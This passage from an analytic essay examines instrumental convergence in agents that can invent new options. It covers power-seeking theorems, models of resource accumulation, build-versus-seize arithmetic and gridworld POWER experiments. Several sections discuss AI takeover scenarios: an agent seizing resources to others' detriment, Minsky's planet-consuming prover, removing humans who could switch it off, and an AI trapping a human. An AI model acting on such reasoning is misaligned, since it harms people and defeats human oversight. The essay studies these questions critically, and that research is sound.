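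The unawareness model also describes an agent that discovers options rather than creating them. Every action the agent might find is in the model from the start, along with its effects and rewards, and exploring only reveals it. Play counts as near-optimal if it comes close to the best policy in this complete model, which may use actions the agent has not yet found.

An invention can increase the number of options left to discover. Building a lathe, for example, lets people make parts that nobody could make before, so j may rise after a success instead of falling. The agent may then never finish searching, and there may be no best policy for it to approach. The model also assumes that exploring leaves the world unchanged, but inventors use up materials and sometimes badly damage their workshops.

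## Does the ability to build new things give an agent reason to accumulate resources?

Inventing uses up materials and energy, and it takes tools and time for testing. An agent that can build more with more resources therefore seems to have a reason to collect them, whatever it later decides to build. Turner and colleagues left this part of Omohundro's claim as a conjecture, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already proved a version of it for their own model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

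### Taking from regions the agent doesn't care about

The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent assigns a number to each region's final state and follows the plan that gives the highest sum. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same number to every state of that region.

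Take a region to which the agent is indifferent, and let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose that:

1. some series of actions in the region produces new resources, returns at every step whatever the agent put in, and uses only resources that the agent can spare from its plans elsewhere;
2. with the new resources, the agent could get more than u from the other regions.

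Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens to a region, and can get at most utility u elsewhere without taking resources from it. If those resources would let the agent get more than u elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region, because the agent loses nothing by disturbing it. If the agent does care about the region, and the region's best and worst states differ in utility by Δ, the agent loses at most Δ by disturbing it. Every optimal plan therefore still extracts resources if they would let the agent get more than u + Δ elsewhere.

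Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Region B starts with four zeros, and region H also has four bits. Suppose the agent wants as many ones as possible in B and is indifferent to H. If it leaves H alone, it ends up with only two ones, because it has to burn two of the bits in B to flip the other two. Burning all of H gives it enough energy to flip all four bits in B.

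This result applies to one goal at a time, whereas the power-seeking theorems rely on counting goals. It depends on whether more resources would serve that goal, so splitting an outcome into variants that are equally good for the goal does not change the result.

However, the model uses fixed lists of resources and actions. The resources can include technology as well as raw materials. For example, an agent may have to own a furnace before it can turn ore into iron. But the modeller has to specify the furnace, the ore, the iron and the conversion at the start, so building the furnace only unlocks an action already on the list.

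Still, the proof requires only that a better plan exists. Someone who can't name any future inventions may have good grounds for thinking that an agent could do more for its goal with more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about a very strong chess program, whose victory is easier to predict than its next move. But deciding whether the second condition holds then requires a judgement about the goal and about technologies that nobody has described, which the theorem doesn't provide. The agent in the model also chooses among all feasible plans, including those that rely on machines it has never built. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient.

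The first condition is stricter than it looks, because the definition requires each action to return everything that went into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later, but solar panels qualify only if a single step is long enough to include that return. The model also ignores how long a plan takes. The agent cares only about final states, so a plan that takes a thousand steps is as good as one that reaches the same state in ten.

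### Counting stocks instead of states

In a comment on Turner's 2019 post about the theorems, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, used a real-time strategy game to explain why resources matter. Players build armies and bases and destroy those of their opponents. Given enough time, they can make, lose or move almost anything on the map, and each change uses up resources. So although the map has an enormous number of possible states, what a player can do much later depends mainly on a few resource counts.

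Wentworth expects the same to hold elsewhere, because only a few of the things an agent can affect nearby make a difference far away, so agents with distant aims will compete to control those few things. Turner largely agreed, but noted that some goals, such as one that rates everything equally, give an agent no reason to care even about those.

We can sometimes rank two positions by comparing their stocks of resources, without listing any states. Suppose one player has 500 units of minerals and 300 of gas, and another has 300 and 200. The first can build anything that the second can, including buildings from an expansion that the publisher hasn't designed yet, provided that buildings require only minerals and gas and that players can leave a surplus unspent. This is an instance of what Tarsney calls inclusion.

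Whether a third player with 600 minerals and 100 gas is ahead of the first depends on how much gas the new buildings need. If players can trade minerals for gas at a fixed rate, we can compare the total value of their resources. Otherwise, we need to know what each building requires. Tarsney's conclusion that power doesn't always rank an agent's options therefore applies to stocks of resources too.

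Inventions can also change which resources matter. The expansion might introduce a third resource that exists only under the second player's base. Before physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, uranium was used mainly to colour glass and ceramics, and few people would have considered it a strategic resource. A list of resources is much shorter than a list of states and goes out of date more slowly, but someone still has to write it in advance. Energy and matter are the safest entries because every device needs them.

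Wentworth's argument is also about the long run. A player who hoards minerals while her opponent builds an army may lose before her stocks make any difference.

### How fast combinations multiply

If inventors make new things by combining old ones, each invention adds to the parts available for the next. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this to an agricultural research station that develops new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, where 1% of all pairs are useful. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield 61 more. If we continue the calculation, the total rises from 210 to about 320, 610, 1,900 and then 19,000.

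Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of possible new ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable. Tsur and Zemel's restatement of his model in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (2006) shows why. Let H be the number of untried combinations, B the research budget, and π(x) the chance that a combination proves useful if researchers spend x on it. If they divide the budget evenly, they get H × π(B/H) useful ideas. When H is very large, each combination gets very little money, and π(B/H) is close to π′(0) × B/H, where π′(0) is the slope of π at zero. H then cancels out, so the number of useful ideas is about π′(0) × B, which depends on the budget but not on the number of combinations.

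The next table shows an example with π(x) = x/(1 + x).

| Untried combinations | Useful ideas with a budget of 100 | Useful ideas with a budget of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 196 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 |

Doubling the budget yields only a third more useful ideas when there are 100 combinations to try, but twice as many when there are a million. So the more untried combinations there are, the more an inventor gains from extra resources. This is the result from models of invention that best supports the idea that agents who can create options will want resources.

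Kauffman and his co-workers allow combinations of any size. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Biocosmology*, use the following equation for the number of things, M, that exist at each step:

M(t + 1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and the sum runs from i = 2 to M. The constant αᵢ is the fraction of combinations of i things that succeed, and μ is the fraction of existing things that disappear. The table below assumes that nothing disappears. In the middle column every combination succeeds, and in the last column one in 100 does.

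| Step | Every combination succeeds | One in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 127 | 6.0 |
| 4 | About 10³⁸ | 6.6 |
| 6 | | 9.1 |
| 7 | | 14 |
| 8 | | 220 |
| 9 | | About 2 × 10⁶⁴ |

In the last column, the total doesn't double in the first six steps, but three more steps take it past 10⁶⁴. A companion paper, *The TAP equation* (2022), calls this "blow-up" (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"). *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that in continuous time the total can become infinite at a definite date, although ageing prevents this in some versions. If μ is above a critical value, the stock of things dies out instead.

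The equation shows how a long period of slow invention can lead to a sudden explosion, but it isn't a forecast of what anyone will build. It includes no limit on matter, and nobody could make 10⁶⁴ tools. It also counts every combination at each step, including those already produced, whereas Weitzman counts only new ones.

The urn model in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* gives much slower growth. An urn contains balls of different colours, which stand for songs, words or inventions. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour. If she has never drawn that colour before, she also adds ν + 1 balls, each in a different colour that is new to the urn. Once she has drawn D different colours, the urn contains roughly νD balls in colours she has not yet drawn.

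If ν is less than ρ, copies of old colours eventually fill most of the urn. The chance of drawing a new colour is then about νD/(ρN), so D grows in proportion to N raised to the power ν/ρ. With ν/ρ = 1/2, a hundred times as many draws produce only ten times as many new colours. If ν equals ρ, D grows like N/log N. If ν is greater than ρ, the chance of drawing a new colour settles at (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), so D grows in proportion to N. With ν = 3 and ρ = 1, that chance is one half.

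In records of written texts, music listening, Wikipedia edits and online tags, the number of different items grew more slowly than the total number of items, as it does when ν is less than ρ. New possibilities can therefore keep appearing even as novelties become rarer.

In the urn model, an agent has no reason to prefer one novelty to another, because each adds the same number of new colours. Similarly, in ofer's tree, every action leads to something new and no action leads to more than the others. Accumulating particular things makes sense only if some of them lead to more new options than others.

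### Which parts are worth having

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) evolved logic circuits to test how inventions build on each other. Their program usually started with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both its inputs are 1. At each step, it wired together two to twelve existing components at random and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit met a need better or more efficiently than any earlier one, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

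Within 250,000 steps, the program built circuits as complex as one that adds two four-bit numbers. With a shorter list of needs, chosen to help with addition, it built an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so random wiring would almost certainly never have found the adder. The simpler needs were essential. When Arthur and Polak removed one need from the shorter list, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, the program didn't find even a two-bit adder in a million steps.

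An agent that wants only the eight-bit adder therefore has a reason to make and keep simpler circuits. But it has no reason to keep every circuit, because most were poor building blocks and a few went into many others. Pursuing the full list of needs also slowed progress, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a four-bit adder. In this experiment, an agent with a particular complex goal would have done best to specialise early, sharing only the most basic parts with agents that had other goals.

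Parts can also lose their value. When the program found a better circuit, it replaced the old one everywhere, which sometimes left a whole series of components with no further use. This is a reason to hold resources with many uses, such as energy, rather than stockpile finished parts.

Arthur and Polak gave the program a list of needs, but no list of circuits. When they used randomly chosen functions as needs, the program often failed to meet them. The method worked best when complicated needs had a regular structure that repeated simpler ones. An inventor with an irregular goal may get little help from earlier inventions.

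How useful a component is also depends on which others an inventor has. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016) measures a component's usefulness by the number of products it can help make, and finds that the ranking of components changes as an inventor acquires more of them. An inventor who always picks the component that is most useful now leads at first, but one who plans ahead can do better later.

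Suppose, for example, that butter appears in ten recipes that each need one other ingredient, and yeast in a hundred recipes that each need four others. A cook who has a random 30% of the other ingredients can expect to make three of the butter recipes but fewer than one of the yeast recipes (100 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8). With 90%, she can expect to make nine butter recipes and about 66 yeast recipes. So for a cook who has few ingredients now, yeast is the better purchase only if she plans to get many of the others.

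Patents provide some evidence from real inventions. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it novel. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examined patents granted from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one code, but that share later fell to about 12%. The number of codes has grown much more slowly since about 1870, yet roughly 60% of new patents still introduce a combination of codes that no earlier patent had. Inventors are not close to running out of new combinations, since the roughly 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs, not counting larger combinations.

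Inventors don't pick these combinations at random. About 40% of patents reuse an existing combination, and inventors use some technologies far more than others. But older technologies aren't much more likely to appear in new patents, so an agent can't identify the most valuable parts by age alone.

These data don't show that owning more parts led anyone to invent more, and they leave out combinations that failed. Also, when examiners introduce a new code, they relabel older patents that fit it, so the record includes combinations of technologies that inventors at the time may not have had names for.

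### Investing first and specialising later

Suppose an agent has one machine and ten days. Each day, every machine can either build a copy of itself or make one unit of whatever the agent wants. If the agent makes goods from the start, it ends up with 10 units. If it spends the first eight days copying, it has 256 machines, which make 512 units in the last two days. The agent could spend those first eight days the same way whether it wanted paperclips, statues or printed proofs.

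Economists have studied this pattern since the mid-20th century. Paul Samuelson and his co-authors called it a turnpike, after the toll roads drivers use for long journeys. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains that, under the classical theorem, the best path over a long enough period quickly approaches a particular level, stays close to it for most of that period and turns towards its final target only near the end. Agents with different final targets can therefore behave alike most of the time. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) illustrates that the best path skips the turnpike if the target is close. In the machine example, an agent with only one or two days gains nothing by copying.

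This form of instrumental convergence doesn't depend on permuting goals, but it does depend on a shared technology. If statues required machines that could carve only stone, the sculptor would have to specialise earlier. Agents that care about what happens along the way, not just the final result, may also have different turnpikes.

An agent that expects future inventions has an added reason to stay on the turnpike, because it should keep its machines general-purpose for the same reason that the carpenter leaves timber uncut. But the prospect of inventions also weakens the case for staying, because a better machine may soon make the copies obsolete.

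Impatience can remove the incentive. If a unit tomorrow is worth γ times a unit today, a day of copying doubles the number of machines but multiplies the value of their output by γ, so copying is never worthwhile if γ is 1/2 or less. A daily risk of losing everything has the same effect. An agent with γ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of surviving each day shouldn't copy either.

Tsur and Zemel find a similar condition for an economy in which a planner chooses how much to spend on research. Growth can continue only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which the planner discounts the future. With a return of 6%, a discount rate of 2% and a moderate preference for steady consumption (σ = 2 in their notation), the economy grows by (6% − 2%)/2 = 2% a year, investing a third of its income and consuming the rest.

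Even an economy patient enough to meet this condition eventually stagnates if it starts with less than a certain amount of capital. If it starts with more than that, but has little capital relative to its knowledge, it first builds up capital and does no research until the two are in balance. This is the clearest example in these models of an agent that accumulates resources in order to invent later.

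### Where the reasons run out

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy needs few resources. In the machine example, an agent that wants only five units can make them in the first five days without copying anything. One that wants a hundred can copy for five days and then make 160 in the remaining five. More machines than that would not help it, so even a slight drawback to making them is a reason to stop. An agent might still want spare machines in case some break, but each spare it makes gives it less reason to make another.

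Invention can also reduce an agent's need for resources. Suppose the agent in the universe of bits discovers how to flip two bits with one unit of energy. It then has to burn only two of the four bits in region H to turn all four zeros in region B into ones. But if region B had a thousand zeros, the agent would still burn everything in H, and each burnt bit would produce two ones instead of one. Better technology therefore reduces the resources an agent needs when its goal has a limit, and makes resources more valuable when it doesn't. So the number of possible inventions doesn't determine whether an agent accumulates resources.

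Useless combinations reduce the gains further. Youn and colleagues give the example of an espresso-making toothbrush. If useful combinations become rarer as the number of parts grows, the number of untried combinations can rise while the return on testing them falls. In Weitzman's model, the return on research does not collapse, because the chance of success depends only on how much researchers spend on each idea. If the best ideas come first, π gets worse over time, and eventually an agent gains more by making things it already knows how to make.

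Testing can also take time that more resources don't shorten. Someone with enough money can test a thousand coatings at once, but she may still have to wait ten years to learn whether any of them lasts ten years outdoors. If each new coating builds on the results of the last test, she can't use most of any extra money until that test ends.

The supply of matter limits what an agent can build, however good its designs are. Cortês and colleagues consider a simple cell with 1,000 genes, each coding for a chain of 1,000 amino acids. This allows 20¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible genomes, and a biosphere with a typical selection of them would need more material than the observable universe contains. They also describe a Lego kit of perhaps 300 pieces that can become a starship, a speeder or a walker, but only one at a time. A child needs more Lego to have all three at once, but not to build them one after another,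 taking each apart before starting the next. Any number of children can use the same instructions, but they can't use the same piece in two models at once.

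## Would an agent that can create options still take them from others?

An agent that wants more resources can buy them, make them or take them from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They didn't prove this, and their model can't express it, because an MDP contains only one agent. Everyone else is part of the transition probabilities, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, and has no options to lose. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower others.

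They cite games in which an agent's goal is to change how much influence a human player has. An agent that tries to reduce the human's influence behaves like an opponent, and one that tries to increase it is helpful. But we can't infer from this whether an agent that only wants options for itself would reduce anyone else's.

Thorstad points out that the conjecture comes without much argument, and suggests one its defenders might give. An agent that wants to keep its options open may take as many resources as it can, both to do more with them and to stop humans from using them against it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a theorem with a similar conclusion, but nobody in their model resists, retaliates or offers to trade. An agent that can invent may also be able to get what it wants without taking anything from anyone.

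### Rival and non-rival means

Economists call something rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Energy, land and computing time are rival, while designs, proofs and other knowledge are non-rival because any number of agents can use them at once. Most new options need both kinds. For example, a new workshop needs a design and land to build on.

Turner and colleagues mention a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computers. The proof is non-rival, so the agent would lose nothing if humans read it too. The agent and humans conflict over the matter and energy used in the search, so a better search method would reduce the conflict.

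Non-rival knowledge can still lead to conflict. Ten fishing crews can use the same design for a bigger net, but they all fish in the same lake, so each crew's larger catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Some knowledge is also valuable only while others lack it. A burglar who has found a flaw in a lock loses the advantage if the owner learns of the flaw and replaces the lock.

Tarsney gives an example in which control over a shared decision isn't rival, though such control often seems rival too. Some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power at the same time. Each has it only because the others don't use theirs, since two friends who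 insisted on different toppings couldn't both succeed.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rival when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. One agent can get the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent try to disempower them. He presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it, and he leaves the exact conditions to later work.

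New options can change those conditions. If the pizzeria starts selling pizzas with different toppings on each half, two friends who disagree no longer need to decide together. But this works only if each friend cares just about her own half. A friend who can't stand the smell of anchovies will still want a say over the other half.

### Build or seize

Suppose an agent needs a water supply, which is worth 100 to it. It can drill a well, which costs 30 and is certain to work, or seize its neighbour's well. An attack costs 10 to prepare and has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the agent gets no water and loses another 50 when the neighbour retaliates.

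Value of building = 100 − 30 = 70

Value of seizing = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 − 10 = 75

An agent that cares only about its own water and costs will seize the well. More generally, let V be the value of the water, b the cost of building, s the cost of an attack, p the chance that it fails and L the additional loss if it does. Seizing is better if

b > s + p(V + L).

The right side is 25 in this example, so the agent would drill if a well cost less than 25. The table shows how its choice changes with other inventions and risks.

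| Change from the original example | Building | Seizing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | Seize |
| A better drill cuts the cost of a well to 20 | 80 | 75 | Build |
| A wall raises the chance that an attack fails to 20% | 70 | 60 | Build |
| The better drill, and a weapon that cuts the cost of an attack to 5 and its chance of failure to 2% | 80 | 92 | Seize |
| Drilling finds water only 80% of the time | 50 | 75 | Seize |

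The last row shows a general disadvantage of new options. They may not work, whereas the neighbour's well already has water in it. If the stakes are high enough, this risk matters more than the cost. For example, if the water were worth 1,000, an 80% chance of finding it by drilling would be worth 800 even if drilling were free, but seizing the well would be worth 885.

Trade is a third possibility. If the neighbour can supply the water at a cost of 5, any price between 5 and 25 is better for both of them than an attack. But the agent has to trust her to keep supplying it, and she has to trust the agent not to attack later.

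A little concern for the neighbour can also change the result. She loses a well worth 100 if the attack succeeds, so her expected loss is 90. In the original example, the agent will drill if it gives her loss more than about 6% of the weight it gives its own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises predictions that AI is on a collision course with humans for assuming that an agent has one overriding goal. Real agents have to balance several goals, as people do when they want both to eat and to lose weight. But those people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their diet when they are less hungry. An agent's concern for its neighbour might likewise give way when it needs the water most.

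In the example so far, one well is enough. If a second well would be worth another 100, the agent would drill one and then seize the neighbour's too, because the attack would still be worth 75. Building therefore replaces taking only if the agent's goal has a limit, or if the agent lacks the time or means to do both.

Tarsney similarly expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they stand to lose a lot by seeking it or already have very good prospects without it. Inventions can improve those prospects. He says the most interesting question is how likely a random agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. As he notes, the answer depends on how much the agent stands to lose and on how goals are distributed, and the theorems supply neither.

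### Would removing others leave more options?

An agent that removes its neighbours also loses whatever they would have done later. This is relevant to Gallow's argument in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent biased towards having more choices might have no reason to get rid of humans.

Gallow assumes a finite number of possible worlds and a fixed set of acts. The agent assigns each world a random value, independent of the values it assigns to the others. The average is the same for every world, and a value is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing a well and drilling one.

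Biases appear when there are more than two acts or several choices in a row. If the values of all worlds also follow the same bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose acts with more certain results. Gallow doubts that this favours inventing, since the results of new technology are hard to predict. But eliminating humanity might be unpredictable too, because the result could depend on how people respond.

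The agent also tends to choose acts that lead to more choices. Suppose it can have one of ten prizes, and each day it must either take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits on the first day with probability 9/10, because nine of the ten prizes come later.

Gallow gives two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the agent would remove humans, who could switch it off and so end its choices. First, a future without humans might contain very few choices, because other agents that think and decide tend to force more decisions. Second, a bias towards acts that may lead to more choices isn't a bias towards acts that guarantee them. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most plans involve playing at least once, so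 other things being equal, an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play.

The first reason doesn't distinguish between other agents giving an agent more decisions to make and giving it more places to reach. A driver in heavy traffic makes more decisions per mile than one on an empty road, but she can't reach more places, and her POWER would be lower if the traffic slowed her down. Other drivers who build roads or open restaurants do give her more places to go. Gallow's argument is therefore more convincing when the other agents are inventors or trading partners than when they are just in the way. It is weaker for an agent that could invent everything the others would have invented.

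His assumption that desires are independent also makes choices matter a lot. Each decision creates new possible worlds, and how much the agent likes one is unrelated to how much it likes the others, even if they differ only in a trivial detail. This is the same problem as with the four gardens. If the agent doesn't care about most of the decisions that humans force on it, it loses nothing it values when it no longer has to make them.

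Gallow adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. He also notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. An agent that needs other people's cooperation may therefore have a reason not to take too much.

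### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), the last in a series of three posts, describes experiments that measure POWER for two agents at once. The agents, H and A, move around a small grid. H stands for a human and A for a powerful AI.

H first learns the best way to move for each of many reward functions while A moves at random. The experimenters then fix H's behaviour and let A learn its best response, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. A state consists of both agents' positions, and an agent's POWER in a state is based on the reward it can expect from there, averaged over many pairs of goals.

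The experimenters varied how similar the two agents' goals were on a three-by-three grid. When both agents had the same reward function, they had equal POWER in each state, and H had more POWER when A was in the centre and could reach other cells quickly. When the reward functions were unrelated, H had more POWER when A was stuck in a corner. The correlation between the agents' POWER across the 81 states was then about −0.5, so states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. With the method they used to mix identical and unrelated goals, the negative correlation disappeared only once the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

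Harris and his co-author call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They found it again in a maze of 31 cells, which has 31 × 31 = 961 states. H had the most POWER when it was at a junction and A was at a dead end.

In these experiments, the agents could pass through each other. When a new rule stopped them from sharing a cell, the effect depended on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart, and their POWER became less opposed. The POWER of far-sighted agents became more opposed. A had the most POWER when it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, where H had little POWER. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the experimenters made the agents more far-sighted.

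The agents with unrelated goals compete even when they can walk through each other because the experimenters defined each goal by drawing a separate reward for every pair of positions. Whenever A moves, H faces a completely different set of rewards, so each agent has strong and arbitrary preferences about where the other one stands. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could pass through each other, A's position would make no difference to H's POWER.

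The results are therefore good evidence for Tarsney's view that power is partly rival when agents disagree about the same outcome and neither defers. They are weaker evidence that agents with unrelated goals will disagree about the same outcomes. The set-up also favours A, because H can't learn to stay out of the corridor. Harris and his co-author say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, a handful out of hundreds of experiments.

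The list of states is also fixed, so neither agent can dig a second exit from the corridor or build a gate. A second exit would make A's position in the corridor much less valuable, and a gate would let A trap H without standing guard.

### What inventions do to conflict

Inventors have a reason to cooperate that owners of rival goods lack. If two agents each have a tonne of ore and swap, they still have one tonne each, but if each knows ten designs the other doesn't and they swap copies, both know twenty. Each can then form 190 pairs of designs instead of 45, including 100 that neither could form before because they combine one design from each agent. An agent that hopes to benefit from the other's next design has a reason to leave the other able to keep inventing. That reason is weaker if the agent can steal the design, or if it invents so much faster that the other's work adds little.

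Inventions can also reduce an agent's need for other agents' resources. An agent that learns to make what it needs from sunlight and common rock has less use for its neighbour's oil. The better drill in the example has the same effect.

But an agent that gets better at making drills may also get better at making weapons. In the fourth row of the table, drilling becomes easier, but the agent still attacks because attacking has improved even more. Some inventions are useful mainly because they deny options to others, as when agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to lock objects away from their opponents. A weapon can even cause a conflict before it exists, because if the neighbour learns that the agent will have one next year, she may attack now, while she still has a chance.

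New designs can also make rival goods more valuable. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton fibre from seeds much faster than people could by hand. It made cotton so profitable that planters in the American South wanted far more land and labour. Settlers and the government took much of that land from Native Americans, and planters forced a growing number of enslaved people to work it.

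## Can power be measured without a list of states?

Harris and his co-author could compute POWER in their maze because it had a fixed set of 961 states. For an agent that invents things, researchers need a different measure, or at least one they can extend as the agent goes along. Candidates from several fields measure an agent's influence on its surroundings, the novelty of what a system produces, or success at tasks.

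We can compare these measures by asking what researchers have to fix in advance, whether the score rises when an agent invents a useful tool, and whether an agent can raise its score with trivial variety.

Two imaginary agents will serve as test cases. The builder lives beside a river. It can stay on its own bank or try to wade across, which works half the time. Then it works out how to build a bridge, and after that it can cross whenever it likes. The scrambler sits at a panel of 20 lights and has one button, which switches each light on or off at random. It can produce more than a million patterns, none of them useful. A good measure of power should go up when the builder gets its bridge and stay low for the scrambler.

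### Influence in bits

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's action A goes in at one end and a later state S′ comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the action can carry about the later state:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

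The maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent might draw its action. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Before it has a bridge, the builder has two actions, staying and wading. The result depends on how often it wades.

| Chance of wading | Chance of ending up across | H(S′) | H(S′ given A) | I(A; S′) |
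|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The maximum is about 0.32 bits, at 40%. Inventing the bridge makes each action lead to one bank for certain, so H(S′ | A) is zero and empowerment rises to 1 bit.

If the scrambler has to press its button at every step, its empowerment is zero, because its action carries no information about which pattern appears. So noise adds nothing to empowerment, however varied it is. But if we replace the button with 20 switches, one for each light, the agent can choose among 2²⁰ patterns. It then has 20 bits of empowerment, twenty times as much as the builder with its bridge, although the patterns are as useless as before.

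Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the measure concerns an agent's potential influence. The action distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to score the agent's situation and doesn't describe what the agent does, so a builder that never crosses its bridge still has 1 bit of empowerment.

To compute empowerment, researchers have to specify the agent's actions, how many steps to look ahead and what counts as a later state. Many use the agent's sensor readings instead of states of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that the choice of sensor determines which parts of the future the agent is trying to control. If the builder's only sensor is a thermometer in the water, the bridge adds nothing to its empowerment. A camera would register any invention in view, but also trivial changes, such as a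 pebble the agent has kicked. The same paper adds noise to the sensor, because an agent that could set a continuous quantity with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment.

The number of steps included in the calculation matters especially for inventions. Suppose the bridge takes ten steps to build. A five-step calculation misses the bridge until it is nearly complete. A twenty-step calculation includes the far bank before building starts, provided that the model already contains the bridge. If the model contains every possible invention, inventing something adds little that the model doesn't already include.

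### Two objections from Turner and colleagues

Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER in an appendix and argue that empowerment can give the wrong answer about control. One of their objections is that the number of steps is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. In some environments the score never converges as the number of steps grows. For example, suppose a lift starts in the lobby, can go to any of four floors, and has to return to the lobby after each trip. Its empowerment is 2 bits for an odd number of steps, because it can end on any of the four floors, and 0 bits for an even number, because it always ends in the lobby.

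They also describe two environments with the same empowerment at every number of steps, though one gives the agent more control. A comparable case is a traveller who chooses between two places for lunch and two places to sleep. In one version, her lunch stop determines where she sleeps, so there are two possible days. In the other, she chooses them separately, so there are four. In both versions she can be in either of two places at noon and either of two at midnight, so her empowerment is 1 bit each time. But only in the second version can she always have both the lunch and the bed she likes best. POWER differs between the two versions because it adds up rewards along the way.

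Turner and colleagues suggest that using whole paths instead of end points could repair the measure. That gives the two travellers 1 bit and 2 bits. But it also counts every visible difference at every step. In ofer's example of the student with the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so an agent with two actions at each step has exactly one bit per step whatever it does.

### Influence over what goals need

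Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare path-based empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and Potham built from goals. For each goal g on a list, let C(g) be the probability that a person would attain g if she pursued it. Her power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum is over the goals and ζ is a number that says how much reliable success counts compared with a long list of doubtful chances.

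Suppose the builder might want to drink from a spring on its own bank or pick an apple on the other. Before it has a bridge, C is 1 for the spring and 1/2 for the apple. With ζ = 2, its power is log₂(1 + 1/4), or about 0.32 bits, and the bridge raises this to 1 bit. Empowerment happens to have the same values here. The two measures differ for the panel of lights, where 20 switches add 20 bits to empowerment but nothing to this measure unless some goal on the list concerns lights.

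Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that power over goals and empowerment are linked by a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens. Power over goals guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and empowerment sets an upper limit on it. High empowerment doesn't guarantee goal revelation, because an agent can have unlimited empowerment over things that no goal requires. High goal revelation doesn't guarantee power over goals either. If somebody swapped the signposts, so that the builder reached the orchard whenever it wanted the spring and the spring whenever it wanted an apple, an observer could still tell which goal it had, but it would attain neither. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three scores were somewhat correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

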